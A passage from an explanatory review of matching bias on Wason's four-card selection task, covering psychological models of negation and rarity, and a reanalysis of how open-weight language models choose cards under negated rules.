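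Klauer and colleagues fitted the model to 18 sets of data, nearly all with at least 300 people. It fitted 16 of them by the usual statistical standard, while a model that assumed people only choose each card separately fitted none. They estimated that about 75% of selections came from reasoning and 25% from separate choices. This reasoning was mostly shallow, since only about 10% of those who reasoned seem to have considered the hidden sides. A substantial share of the few correct answers probably came from people who chose each card separately and happened to pick the A and the 4.

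The model has ten adjustable values to explain 16 frequencies, so it might fit well even if it were wrong. To check this, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial data sets with the usual features of results on the task, such as many choices of A and 3 and few correct answers. The model failed to fit 95% of them, which suggests that it is not flexible enough to fit any data set. They also tested whether the values measured what they were supposed to. For example, when they advised people to consider what could be on the back of every card, the estimated share of people doing so went up.

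An experiment that Wason published in 1969 is also hard for the model to explain. Prompts to think about the hidden sides led 53% of people to choose the A, the 3 and the 4. The model's reasoners never choose these three cards together, so the model can explain this only as a result of separate choices, which is hard to believe of the most popular answer. Researchers also still disagree about how to compare theories of the task. David Kellen and Klauer, whose abstract appears in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), complain that researchers have let theories multiply without evaluating them comprehensively.

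The model did not fit well when Stahl and colleagues first applied it to rules with negation. After they added a parameter for how often people switch to a negative test strategy, it fitted the data from the first experiment and from both the implicit and explicit halves of the second. In the first experiment, the estimated rate of switching was close to zero for rules with no negation or two, and close to 100% for rules with one. The estimated chances of choosing each card independently hardly differed between the rules, so in the model, matching comes almost entirely from the people who reason.

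This result supports the negative test strategy, but only indirectly. Evans and Over had proposed the switch beforehand, but the researchers added it to the model only after the simpler version failed. No one asked the volunteers what they were testing. It is also hard to believe that the share of people who switch really jumps from almost nobody to almost everybody, so the switching rate may reflect some other process that makes people treat the A and the 3 as a pair.

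### How the relevance theory can respond

Relevance theorists could drop the assumption that people judge each card separately. Klauer and colleagues note that people might judge the relevance of combinations of cards. This fits well with how negation works in ordinary conversation. "If A, then not 3" denies that A and 3 go together, so it makes people think of A and 3 together. They might then turn both cards without forming an opposite rule or testing anything.

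The results of the first experiment are compatible with this view. How often people chose each printed card changed little when the researchers added "not" to the consequent. Among people who turned the A, 51% also turned the 3 under the plain rule and 61% under the negated one, while the share who turned the 4 went from 12% to 11%. The "not" did seem to link people's choices of the two named cards, the A and the 3. Among people who left the A, 49% turned the 3 under the plain rule, about the same as among those who turned the A, but only 39% did under the negated rule. A theory of relevant pairs and a theory of negative tests can both explain this pattern.

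Two other findings favour relevance. The first is that matching answers come quickly and are more common under time pressure. The negative test strategy requires an extra step, forming the opposite of the rule, which hurried people should be more likely to skip. A defender of that strategy could say that the step is quick and needs little thought, but the two theories would then be hard to tell apart. The second finding is how much of the bias explicit cards remove. Stahl and colleagues begin by arguing that it is hard to see why explicit cards would block a switch in strategy, yet their model explains the weaker bias partly by estimating that people switched less often. They also suggest that explicit cards reduce the confusion that negated antecedents cause, but this too gives the wording of the cards a larger role than the original accounts did.

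The eye-tracking reanalysis in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?* counts against the claim that relevance alone determines which cards people select. Evans's revised theory no longer makes that claim, and Stahl and colleagues present their extended model as one way to make the revised theory precise. The data therefore count strongly against separate relevance judgements as the main cause of matching, but not against the idea that people form a first impression favouring the named pair, which they may then accept or reject by reasoning.

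Researchers could separate the remaining possibilities by letting people turn over their chosen cards and asking what each one shows about the rule. For "if A, then not 3", a blind reader would say that an A with a 3 supports the rule. A negative tester would say that it counts against the rule, and might also accept the rule too readily after finding an A with a 7. People who chose A and 3 only because the pair came to mind would have no particular reason to accept the rule too readily.

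## The view that choosing named items is a sensible search for evidence

The theories covered so far treat turning the A and the 3 to test "if A, then 3" as a mistake, and disagree about its cause. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater think psychologists have been judging people by the wrong standard. In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994), they argue that people treat the puzzle like a question about the world, where a few observations can make a rule more or less likely but rarely settle it. People should then pick the cards they can expect to learn most from, which Oaksford and Chater call optimal data selection. By this standard, the A and the 3 are good choices, and a "not" in the rule changes which cards are worth turning.

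Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. You could question someone who has eaten tripe, someone who hasn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well. The tripe eater is clearly worth asking, since feeling sick would support the hypothesis and feeling well would refute it. There is no point asking the person who hasn't eaten tripe, because the hypothesis covers only people who have. Of the other two, only the person who feels well could refute the hypothesis, and only if they had eaten tripe. Few people eat tripe, so they probably haven't. But if the sick person has eaten it, that would be quite a coincidence unless the hypothesis were true.

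### Working out what each card is worth

In the model, people compare two hypotheses: that the rule holds, and that the two sides of the cards are unrelated. If P is the probability that the rule holds, their uncertainty in bits is

−[P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)]

Uncertainty is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. A card's expected information gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after turning the card, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

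Suppose someone thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, that one card in ten has an A, and that 20% of the cards without an A have a 3. The value of turning the A works out like this:

1. If the rule holds, there must be a 3 on the back. If the sides are unrelated, the chance of a 3 is 20%. The overall chance is therefore 60%.
2. Finding a 3 raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 0.5/0.6, or 83%. That leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty.
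3. Finding any other number, which has a 40% chance, refutes the rule and leaves no uncertainty.
4. The average uncertainty left is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.39 bits, so the expected gain is 0.61 bits.

The same steps give the other gains. Here "B" stands for any letter except A, and "4" for any number except 3.

| Card turned | Possible find | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if unrelated | Expected gain (bits) |
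|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (TA) | 3 | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| 3 (TC) | A | 36% | 10% | 0.07 |
| 4 (FC) | A | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| B (FA) | 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

A pack of 100 cards shows where the 36% comes from. If the rule holds, all 10 cards with an A have a 3, and so do 18 of the other 90. So 10 of the 28 cards with a 3 have an A.

Turning over the 4 could refute the rule, but the chance of that is 5%. Turning over the 3 cannot refute it, but there is a 23% chance of finding an A, which would raise the probability of the rule to 78%. The expected information gain is therefore slightly higher for the 3. People also choose cards with higher expected gains more often. Across 34 versions of the task with plain rules and 845 participants, 89% chose the TA card, 62% TC, 25% FC and 16% FA.

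TC beats FC only if both the antecedent and the consequent are rare. Oaksford and Chater call the assumption that they are rare the rarity assumption, and defend it by pointing out that most words, such as "table", "car" or "gorilla", apply to few things. It is less obvious that people assume rarity when reasoning about letters and numbers on cards. In *Conditional Probability and the Cognitive Science of Conditional Reasoning*, Oaksford and Chater reply that people approach abstract puzzles with the strategies that have worked for them in everyday reasoning.

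### Adding a "not" to the rule

If the rule is changed to "if A, then not 3" and beliefs about the pack stay the same, the consequent, "not 3", is true of 80% of the cards without an A.

| Card turned | Possible find | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if unrelated | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (TA) | 3 | 0% | 20% | 0.11 |
| 3 (FC) | A | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 4 (TC) | A | 12% | 10% | 0.001 |
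| B (FA) | 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The 4 now provides almost no information. Most cards have a number other than 3, so an A behind one of them is about as likely whether or not the rule holds. The 3 is about 50 times as informative. It is the better number card under both rules, because an A behind it would support the plain rule and refute the negated one. Someone could therefore prefer the 3 both times without overlooking the "not" or being drawn to the named number. Named items are informative because they tend to be rare, while their negations cover many cases.

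The number of cases a negation covers depends on its contrast class, the set of alternatives people consider. In Oaksford and Chater's example, hearing that Johnny didn't serve tea suggests that he served another drink, probably coffee and probably not whisky. The contrast class is usually larger than the named item but smaller than the set of everything else. This may also explain why realistic content suppresses matching bias. If "not tea" means coffee, tea and coffee are both fairly rare categories, and the negated rule works like a rule without negation.

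The account needs a further assumption to explain why people choose the FC card more often when the consequent is negated. The FC card's gain is about 0.05 bits under both rules, while the A card's gain falls from 0.61 to 0.11 with the negation, although people turn the A card about as often. Oaksford and Chater assume that cards compete, so a choice depends on a card's value relative to the others. They add 0.1 to each gain and divide by the average for the four cards. In the example, negating the consequent then doubles the FC card's score from 0.54 to 1.08, and the A card still has the highest score.

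David Hardman tested this idea in 1998 by replacing some of the cards with copies of others. If the idea is right, people should choose an unhelpful card more often when the others are no better. But in one of his experiments, people did not choose the FA card more often when the helpful cards were removed. In *Optimal data selection*, a 2003 review and revision of the theory, Oaksford and Chater respond that people may first decide which cards are worth considering, then weigh those cards against each other. This could explain Hardman's result, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

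Rules with a negated antecedent are harder for this view to explain. "If not A, then 3" puts a common category in the "if" part and a rare one in the "then" part, like the claim that all black things are ravens. Anyone who accepted the figures above would know the rule was false before turning a card. In 1994 Oaksford and Chater supposed that people avoid this conclusion by treating "not A" as rarer than it is. They cited evidence that people take longer to understand this rule than any of the others, including the one with two negatives. By 2003 they thought this explanation was probably mistaken, and that people allow the rule more exceptions.

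The original model also gives the FA card a gain of zero under every rule, so it does not predict that people will turn that card more often when the rule names it. But in the first experiment by Stahl and colleagues, naming the card more than doubled how often people turned it. The revised model can account for this because it keeps the overall share of 3s the same under both hypotheses. If every A has a 3, there must be fewer 3s among the other cards, so turning the FA card provides some information, and provides more when the antecedent is common.

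### How well the model fits

Across the four rules, the 1994 model's values for the cards had a rank correlation of .92 with how often people had chosen each card in earlier studies. Oaksford and Chater tested the revised model more strictly, against the exact selection rates in six experiments. When they estimated the probabilities separately for each rule, the model passed this test in all 24 cases. As the theory predicts, the estimated probability of the consequent was higher when it was negated (.53 on average) than when it was affirmative (.36).

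However, this procedure uses two adjustable values to fit four selection rates. When every "not" had to raise the probability by the same amount, leaving three adjustable values for 16 rates, the statistical test rejected the model overall. It also rejected a competing model based on mental models, by almost the same margin. An estimate of .53 is also much lower than 90%, the share of single digits that are not 3. A contrast class can exclude some of the other digits, but it is hard to see which ones people would leave out.

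The combinations of cards that people choose fit the 1994 model less well. For "if A, then not 3", the model predicts that people who turn the A will be less likely to turn the 3, but Stahl and colleagues found that they were more likely to.

### Cognitive effects and effort

In 1995, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed another account, in which people's choices are sensible but do not depend on probabilities. It draws on relevance theory, a theory of communication which holds that a statement is more relevant when it changes a person's beliefs more (its "cognitive effects") and takes less effort to process. On this account, people infer the consequences of the rule that come to mind most easily, stop when one seems relevant enough, and turn the cards that would check it.

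People can easily infer from "if A, then 3" that there should be cards with both an A and a 3, so they turn the A and the 3. A card that breaks the rule is harder to think of, because it has an A without a 3. Such a card is easier to think of for the negated rule, "if A, then not 3", because it has both an A and a 3, which people can picture directly. They look for it by turning the A and the 3, which is the correct choice for this rule.

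Evans also explains matching by relevance, but in his original theory relevance is a property of the single cards that the rule brings to mind. For Sperber and his colleagues, it is a property of a consequence of the rule, which often involves two cards. Their account fits the evidence that people choose the A and the 3 as a pair. It may also explain why explicit negations on the cards weaken matching, since a card that reads "a number which is not 3" makes the negative case easy to think of whatever the rule. But Stahl and colleagues point out that Sperber's group made the argument about negation explicitly only for "if A, then not 3", so its implications for negated antecedents are less clear.

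The theory predicts that people will do better on plain rules if the violating case matters more to them. For example, experimenters can tell people that a machine should print cards according to the rule "if there is a circle, then the card is blue", but has started printing red circles. This gives people a reason to think about circles that are not blue. Oaksford and Chater accept that such stories affect choices, but explain the effect by the consequences of missing a fault. The basic information-gain model leaves out such consequences, so they use a different version for these tasks.

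### Separating rarity from naming

If people choose cards for their information value, making a category more or less common should change their choices. Kris Kirby had people check cards that a computer had printed with a number on one side and a plus or minus sign on the other. The share of people choosing the false-consequent (FC) card rose from 49% when the antecedent was true of only one number in 1,001 to 73% when it was true of all but one. This fits optimal data selection, but Kirby had predicted it on the simpler assumption that people look for violations and consider how likely they are to find one. Choices of other cards are more useful for comparing the accounts, since people also turned the false-antecedent (FA) card more often when the antecedent was common, although it cannot reveal a violation.

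Later attempts had mixed results. Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues reported three experiments in 1999, and only the first showed trends in the expected direction. In the other two, they described a pack of 1,000 cards and said that the four cards came from a smaller random sample of it. Oaksford and Chater object that people may not have expected the sample to resemble the pack. Oaksford and Wakefield (2003), in *Data selection and natural sampling*, used the materials from the third experiment without the extra sampling step, and showed people 40 cards one at a time in the stated proportions. They found the predicted effects of probability. People seem to take rarity into account when they have experienced it, but this doesn't show that they assume it when told nothing about the pack.

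None of these experiments separated rarity from naming. In the usual task the named items are also the rare ones, because the rule names only one letter and one number. Separating the two requires a rule that names something common. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 10 and the rule is "if A, then a number from 1 to 8". The consequent is affirmative, but it is as common as "not 3" was in the example. The expected gains are therefore the same as before, at 0.001 bits for a card with a number from 1 to 8 and 0.05 bits for a card with a 9 or 10. Someone guided by naming should choose the card with a number from 1 to 8, while someone guided by information should choose the card with a 9 or 10.

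Hiroshi Yama (2001) used this kind of contrast in four experiments. He varied the size of the category in the consequent independently of whether the consequent contained a negation. Both had an effect, and he concluded that matching bias combines a judgement of relevance based on naming with a search for informative data. Yama (2002) later fitted this result into dual-process theory, a family of theories that includes Evans's heuristic-analytic theory.

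Evans replied in 2002 with two main objections. One concerned the matching index Yama had used. The other was that Yama's idea of matching bias did not correspond to Evans's recent work, which emphasised implicit negation. Varying the "not" in the rule therefore tests only part of Evans's explanation. Yama answered both points and proposed a broader framework in which people's goals and the context help determine what is relevant. If the amalgam view is right, the matching index overstates the effect of naming an item, because rarity also contributes to the index.

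Oaksford and Moussakowski (2004), in *Negations and natural sampling in data selection*, reused Yama's materials. They describe his results as favouring the heuristic account, and their first experiment replicated them with Western participants. Their second experiment showed people 50 cards one at a time, in proportions that reflected the probabilities. Its results supported contrast classes and were inconsistent with the heuristic account. Together, the experiments suggest that how the cards are presented strongly affects people's choices. Seeing many cards makes their frequencies obvious and gives people repeated choices instead of one decision about four cards. Yama's version is closer to the task in which psychologists discovered matching bias, so the second experiment is weak evidence that rarity causes the bias in that task.

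### Explicit negations and the four cards

Oaksford and Chater's appeal to rarity does not explain why the wording of the cards matters. A card reading "a number which is not 3" belongs to the same large category as a card reading "4", so the two should have the same information value. Yet explicit negations on the cards weaken matching bias a good deal.

Oaksford replied in 2002 that the result might not come from how people normally interpret language. He argued that contrast classes also explain the effects of negation on other reasoning tasks, including some that matching does not explain, and that one anomaly should not outweigh this. But the result is hard to treat as a peculiarity of the selection task, because explicit negation also reduces matching when people judge which cases make a rule true or false.

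A later answer concerns conditional inference, in which people decide what follows from a rule and a further fact. Given "if A, then 3", people are less ready to conclude that there is no A when they learn that the number is 7, which negates 3 only implicitly, than when they learn that it is not 3. In three experiments, Vance and Oaksford (2021), in *Explaining the implicit negations effect in conditional inference*, created or removed this effect by changing what people learned from experience about how likely the different members of a contrast class were. This is the best evidence that contrast classes can explain an effect that was once evidence against them. However, it comes from a different task, and people may not have similar expectations about ordinary letters and numbers.

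Researchers also dispute whether choosing the 3 is rational at all. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis, which updates probabilities using evidence, agrees with logic. He is right if the rule is about only the four cards on the table, because nothing on the back of the 3 could then make the rule false. The 3 becomes useful if the cards are a sample from a larger pack, or if people want to know whether letters and numbers are connected in general. Oaksford and Chater defended their analysis as both normatively and psychologically sound in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). In their 2003 review, they accepted that beliefs about rarity become irrelevant once people realise that the rule applies only to the four cards.

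People do search for counterexamples in some tasks where the set of cases is clearly limited. In a 1970 experiment, participants tested the sentence "all the triangles are black" by asking for shapes from two boxes, one with 15 black shapes and the other with 15 white ones. Everyone asked for all 15 white shapes, and no one asked for more than nine black ones. The limited set could explain this, but so could the fact that half of the shapes were black, which breaks the rarity assumption. In 1997 Oaksford, Chater and two colleagues varied the proportions in a similar task with stacks of cards. As the property in the consequent became more common, people chose fewer of the cards that had it and more of those that didn't. This also happened when all the stacks were the same size, so people were not just choosing from the smallest one.

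## Language models on the four-card task

In March 2026, Abe and colleagues published what seems to be the only study that gave language models all four versions of the rule. They concluded that the models' errors fit matching bias better than confirmation bias. Their data support this for the models that had to answer immediately, but most of the reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, showed little or no matching.

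### The problems and the models

Half of the 160 problems used descriptive rules, which linked unrelated things such as symbols and colours. The other half used deontic rules, about what people must or must not do. For each kind, the researchers had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro fill in templates to make 20 rules, which they corrected by hand. They then made three more versions of each rule by adding "not" to the antecedent, the consequent or both. In the deontic rule "If the lamp is on, then the visitor must enter the room", for example, the negated antecedent was "if the lamp is not on" and the negated consequent was "must not enter". The researchers left out rules about what people may do because nothing can break them; a visitor who may enter the room can also stay outside.

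Each prompt contained a rule, four numbered cards, and an instruction to choose which cards to turn over without turning more than necessary. An answer counted as correct only if it contained both right cards and no others. Picking two cards at random would be correct one time in six.

All nine models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and date from 2024 and 2025. Four are reasoning models. The other five could write at most 10 tokens (words or parts of words), too few to work through a problem. The table gives the share of problems each model got right when given no worked examples.

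| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Every model did better on the deontic rules, by 5 to 45 percentage points. People also find such rules easier. The best model made no mistakes on them, while the worst did about as well as random guessing. The high scores may partly reflect memorization, since the selection task is famous and the models' training text may have included both the task and its solution.

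### Matching indices for the models

Abe and colleagues did not compute a matching index, but their selection rates are enough to calculate one. The figures below are for gpt-oss-20b on the deontic rules, with the lamp rule representing all 20.

| Rule | Named antecedent card | Unnamed antecedent card | Named consequent card | Unnamed consequent card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If on, must enter | 100% | 0% | 45% | 55% |
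| If on, must not enter | 100% | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| If not on, must enter | 20% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| If not on, must not enter | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 57.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% | 27.5% |

The antecedent index is 57.5 − 42.5 = 15 points, and the consequent index is 72.5 − 27.5 = 45 points. Both indices are zero for gpt-oss-120b, which made no mistakes on these rules. On the same scale, participants in Stahl and colleagues' first experiment scored 19 points for the letters and 25 for the numbers.

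The human and model tests differ too much to support the conclusion that gpt-oss-20b is almost twice as prone to matching as people are. The human figures come from over 1,300 people who each solved one problem about letters and numbers. The model's figures come from a single system that solved 80 problems about lamps, lawyers and guards and was told to turn as few cards as possible. Realistic content usually weakens matching in people, so the descriptive rules make for a fairer comparison. On those rules, the consequent index for gpt-oss-20b is −5.

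The next table gives the indices for all nine models, rounded to the nearest point.

| | Deontic, antecedent | Deontic, consequent | Descriptive, antecedent | Descriptive, consequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | −9 | −10 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 1 | 0 | −6 | −8 |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 5 | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 15 | 45 | −1 | −5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 11 | 24 | 71 |
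| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 58 | −11 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −31 | 20 | 10 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3 | 79 | 55 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −5 | 21 | 70 | 40 |
| People (letters and numbers) | | | 19 | 25 |

On descriptive rules, the consequent index lies between −10 and 4 for the reasoning models and between 23 and 71 for the others. Model size does not explain the gap, since Llama has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and Qwen3 14B has a fifth as many.

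### Matching, confirmation and blindness

The results are strong evidence against confirmation bias, which predicts that models will choose TC more often than FC. Averaged over the four rules, the models chose FC more often in 17 of 18 comparisons (nine models, two kinds of rule). The exception was Gemma 3 4B on descriptive rules, where the rates were close, at 24% for TC and 21% for FC.

On deontic rules without negation, OLMo turned the true-consequent (TC) card 90% of the time and the false-consequent (FC) card 10% of the time. When the rule said "must not", it turned the TC card in none of the problems and the FC card in all of them. Under both kinds of rule, it favored the card that the rule named. If the study had used only rules without negation, the results would have looked like a strong confirmation bias.

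gpt-oss-20b responded to negation, so Abe and colleagues' description of matching bias as a tendency to overlook negation is wrong for this model. A positive index is also not enough to support that description. With an affirmative antecedent, gpt-oss-20b turned the named consequent card 45% of the time under "must" and 95% of the time under "must not". The two rates would have been about the same if it had missed the "not". It also nearly stopped turning the named antecedent card when the antecedent contained a "not".

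A better explanation is that gpt-oss-20b finds violations more easily when the rule names them, as Sperber, Cara and Girotto argued people do. "Must not enter" names the act that would break the rule, unlike "must enter". It is harder to say why the effect vanished on the descriptive rules.

Gemma 3 27B comes much closer to the human pattern. On descriptive rules with an affirmative antecedent and no "not" in the consequent, it turned the named consequent card 90% of the time but never turned the false-consequent (FC) card, so it got all 20 problems wrong. When the consequent contained a "not", the named card was the FC card, and the model turned it in 19 of 20 problems. As with people, the model may miss the "not" in the consequent, or it may understand it but still favour the named card. The model did respond to a "not" in the antecedent, turning the correct, unnamed card about 90% of the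 time, although it also turned the named one in 45% of problems.

Gemma 3 4B had more trouble with the antecedent. On descriptive rules, it turned the named antecedent card at least 85% of the time, whether or not the antecedent was negated. Negation still had some effect, since the model turned the other antecedent card in about half of the problems with a negated antecedent and in none of the others.

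### How far the selection rates support matching

Abe and colleagues look for matching by comparing cards that are named in the rule with unnamed cards that have the same logical role, following the method in *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning*. The comparison is least informative for FC cards, because turning one is always correct. A model that turns FC cards more often when they are named in the rule may be matching, or those problems may just be easier for it.

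TC cards are better evidence, since choosing one is always a mistake. All five models without reasoning training made this mistake more often when the rule named the card, on both kinds of rule. Llama, for example, turned the TC card in 62.5% of deontic problems where the rule named it and in none where it didn't. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b turned it in 52.5% and 7.5% of these problems, respectively, and the other three never made this mistake on deontic rules.

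Results for the FA cards, which are also always wrong, are more mixed. Abe and colleagues mention one exception to matching, in which reasoning models tend to choose FA more often when a descriptive rule doesn't name it. But Gemma 3 4B and 12B showed the same pattern on deontic rules, and so did Llama on descriptive ones. Gemma 3 12B turned the FA card in 75% of plain deontic problems. In one of them, the rule was that a guard had to unlock a door if it was sunny, and the model chose the cards reading "Sunny" and "Rainy", which neither matching nor confirmation predicts.

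The order of the cards may also matter. In all five sample problems in the paper, the named items are on cards 1 and 3. If the other problems use the same order, a model that tends to answer "1, 3" would get the same index as one that picks the cards named in the rule. Most models could only have this tendency for some rules, because they changed their choice of antecedent card when the rule changed. Shuffling the cards would show whether the models choose cards by position or by the words in the rule.

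The cards also vary in how they express negation. One rule says that a lawyer needs to file a document if a car is not in front of the building. The card for an unfiled document reads "Document not filed", an explicit negation, while the card for a car that is not in front of the building reads "Car in the parking lot", an implicit one. Explicit negations weaken matching in people, so mixing the two could hide some of the bias or make it differ between the two halves of a rule. On this problem Gemma 3 27B chose the right document card but the wrong car card, as it would if explicit wording helped. One answer is very weak evidence, but the researchers could test this by writing each card both ways.

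Each selection rate for a single rule version comes from only 20 problems, so one changed answer moves it by 5 points, and a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The large indices, such as 71 and 79, are well beyond what chance would produce. Indices of 5 or 10 points, in either direction, are too small to interpret on their own.

### Why reasoning models turned extra cards

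The reasoning models lean slightly in the opposite direction on descriptive rules, in a pattern that the averages don't show. Of the 80 descriptive problems, gpt-oss-120b answered 24 incorrectly, and in 20 of those it chose both correct cards and at least one more.

The prompt may be the cause. Unlike the instructions in Wason's task, the sample prompt that Abe and colleagues print does not specify what kind of thing is on each side of the cards. Its rule is that a spiral must have a primary colour on its opposite side, and the cards show a spiral, a triangle, red and green. The intended answer is the spiral and the green card. But the prompt does not rule out a spiral on the back of the triangle. That would break the rule, because a triangle is not a primary colour, so the triangle card is worth checking too.

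A similar problem arises when the antecedent is negated. Under one rule, cards without a musical note must not have a word for a feeling on the other side. The cards show a note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the intended answer is the percent sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also turned "Fast". Abe and colleagues find this answer hard to interpret, but it makes sense if the models applied the rule literally. The "Fast" card does not show a musical note, so the rule applies to it, and its back could have a feeling word.

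The table below shows how often the four reasoning models turned each of the two kinds of unnecessary card on descriptive rules, and whether this literal reading would give them a reason to turn it.

| Rule | FA turned | Reason to turn FA? | TC turned | Reason to turn TC? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | 25% | Yes | 5% | No |
| If A, then not 3 | 3% | No | 6% | No |
| If not A, then 3 | 4% | Yes | 33% | Yes |
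| If not A, then not 3 | 0% | No | 53% | Yes |

Seven of the eight rates fit. The exception is the FA card under "if not A, then 3", which the models hardly ever turned. The literal reading also fits some rules better than others. A rule that begins "if a number is not prime" does not obviously cover a card with a letter on it, which may be one reason the models turned the TC card in only some problems.

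If this explanation is right, the reasoning models' descriptive scores understate how well they reason, and the negative indices do not reflect reverse matching. Part of the advantage for deontic rules would also come from the prompt, because it is easier to guess what is on the back of a card about a visitor or a guard. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what is on each side of the cards would test all of this.

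### Worked examples and step-by-step prompting

Abe and colleagues also gave the models two solved problems first, one deontic and one descriptive. They chose examples whose answers differed from those of the corresponding test problems, so that copying an answer would not help.

The two examples raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on deontic rules from 67.5% to 91.2% and lowered its consequent index from 45 to −6. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 78.7%, and its index fell from 20 to −3. Since the examples removed the bias, it is unlikely to be a fixed inability to process "not". In people, by contrast, explicit cards and warnings about the named cards reduced matching without producing more correct answers. The examples may have helped more because they showed the models what a correct answer looks like.

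After OLMo saw the examples, its consequent matching index on deontic rules fell from 79 to 4, but its accuracy rose only from 36.2% to 38.8%. It then never turned the TA card when the antecedent was affirmative, and often turned both consequent cards instead. Choosing both cards cancels out in the index, so a score near zero does not necessarily mean good reasoning.

The researchers also asked the five models without reasoning training to work through the problems step by step, using up to several thousand tokens. The results for deontic rules were inconsistent.

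| Model | Accuracy, immediate answer | Accuracy, step by step | Consequent index, immediate answer | Consequent index, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 38.8% | 21 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% | 43.8% | 20 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% | 62.5% | 11 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 83.8% | 58 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% | 57.5% | 79 | 61 |

When given room to think, Llama matched less, as one might expect given that time pressure tends to increase matching in people. Gemma 3 27B matched much more and made more mistakes. On descriptive rules, its consequent index rose from 71 to 78, and it never chose the unnamed consequent card in 80 problems. Gemma 3 4B also matched more but became more accurate, which is possible because the named consequent card is the correct one under half of the rules.

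On descriptive rules, Llama's consequent index fell from 34 to 8 when it worked step by step, but its accuracy also fell, from 52.5% to 45%. Writing out steps therefore does not fully explain why the reasoning models match so little. Their training probably matters too, since it rewards steps that lead to right answers, but the study cannot separate the effect of training from other differences between the models.

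### Earlier tests and other puzzles

The best-known earlier study found less matching bias in models than in people, but it used the term differently. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (journal version titled *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*), gave the selection task to five models and to people recruited online. Both groups had to choose exactly two cards. People most often chose TA and TC, which the researchers call matching bias. The models chose this pair less often than people did and the correct pair more often.

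In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of choosing the correct pair over TA and TC were between 10 and 24 times as high for the language models as for the faster human participants. The language models' odds of choosing FA and TC, two useless cards, over TA and TC were also at least 10 times as high, so they were not simply more logical than those participants.

These results are weak evidence about matching, because nearly all of the rules were affirmative and confirmation bias would explain the same choices. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately kept negation out of their nonsense-word rules because it might have confused the results. Two of their realistic rules did contain "must not", and for these the researchers' label for matching answers is wrong. One of the two rules is that meat must not be expired. The TC card reads "expires tomorrow" and the FC card reads "expired yesterday",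 so the FC card shows the item named in the rule. A model that chose cards by matching would get this problem right, but the researchers would not count its answer as matching.

The pattern of errors also depended on the scoring. The researchers scored each possible answer by how much the question raised its probability, rather than having the models write an answer. When they used the plain probabilities instead, some models' errors looked more like people's, and one model, PaLM 2-L, got over 75% right in every condition. Changing the order of the cards had less effect, which makes the fixed order in the samples from Abe and colleagues slightly less of a concern, though the models were different.

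Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, tested mainly small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on 350 problems. The models solved about 30% of the problems that used social rules, such as needing a licence to drive. Chance was one in six, and people solve about 70%. The models often left out both antecedent cards, whereas people nearly always choose at least one. This differs from matching and confirmation, which would both lead a model to turn the TA card on a plain rule. Seals and Shalin did not vary negation, so their study does not test for matching.

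*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that models on the selection task were strongly biased toward pattern matching over deduction from the rule. The term "pattern matching" is too loose for this finding to count as evidence of matching bias.

The closest later work, *Failing to Falsify* (2026), uses another of Wason's puzzles, in which models try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and learning whether each one fits. The puzzle is good for studying confirmation bias, because a model can either keep proposing sets that fit its current guess or try ones that might refute it. But the model never sees the rule, so it has no named items to match. Confirmation bias on this puzzle wouldn't rule out matching bias on the four-card task.

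No one seems to have published a four-card test with negated rules on models released in 2026. Three of the reasoning models from 2025 got at least 97.5% of the deontic problems right, so newer models would probably make few errors to analyse on those problems. Descriptive rules would be more informative, provided the prompt described what was on both sides of the cards.

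## Language models answering negated questions and matching negated descriptions

Many people ask chatbots questions that contain a "not". The rule in the four-card task names the tempting item, whereas the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't mention Madrid. In a question, matching therefore means giving the answer that would be correct if the "not" were removed, which here is Madrid. A search for a photo "without dogs" can go wrong in the same way and return a photo with dogs.

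### Asking the same question with and without "not"

The simplest test is a minimal pair, two questions that differ only in the word "not". For example, the options might be "dog" and "trout", and the questions "Which is a mammal?" and "Which is not a mammal?" The right answer changes between the two questions, so a tester can count how often the given answer stays the same. The table shows what five imaginary answerers would score over many such pairs.

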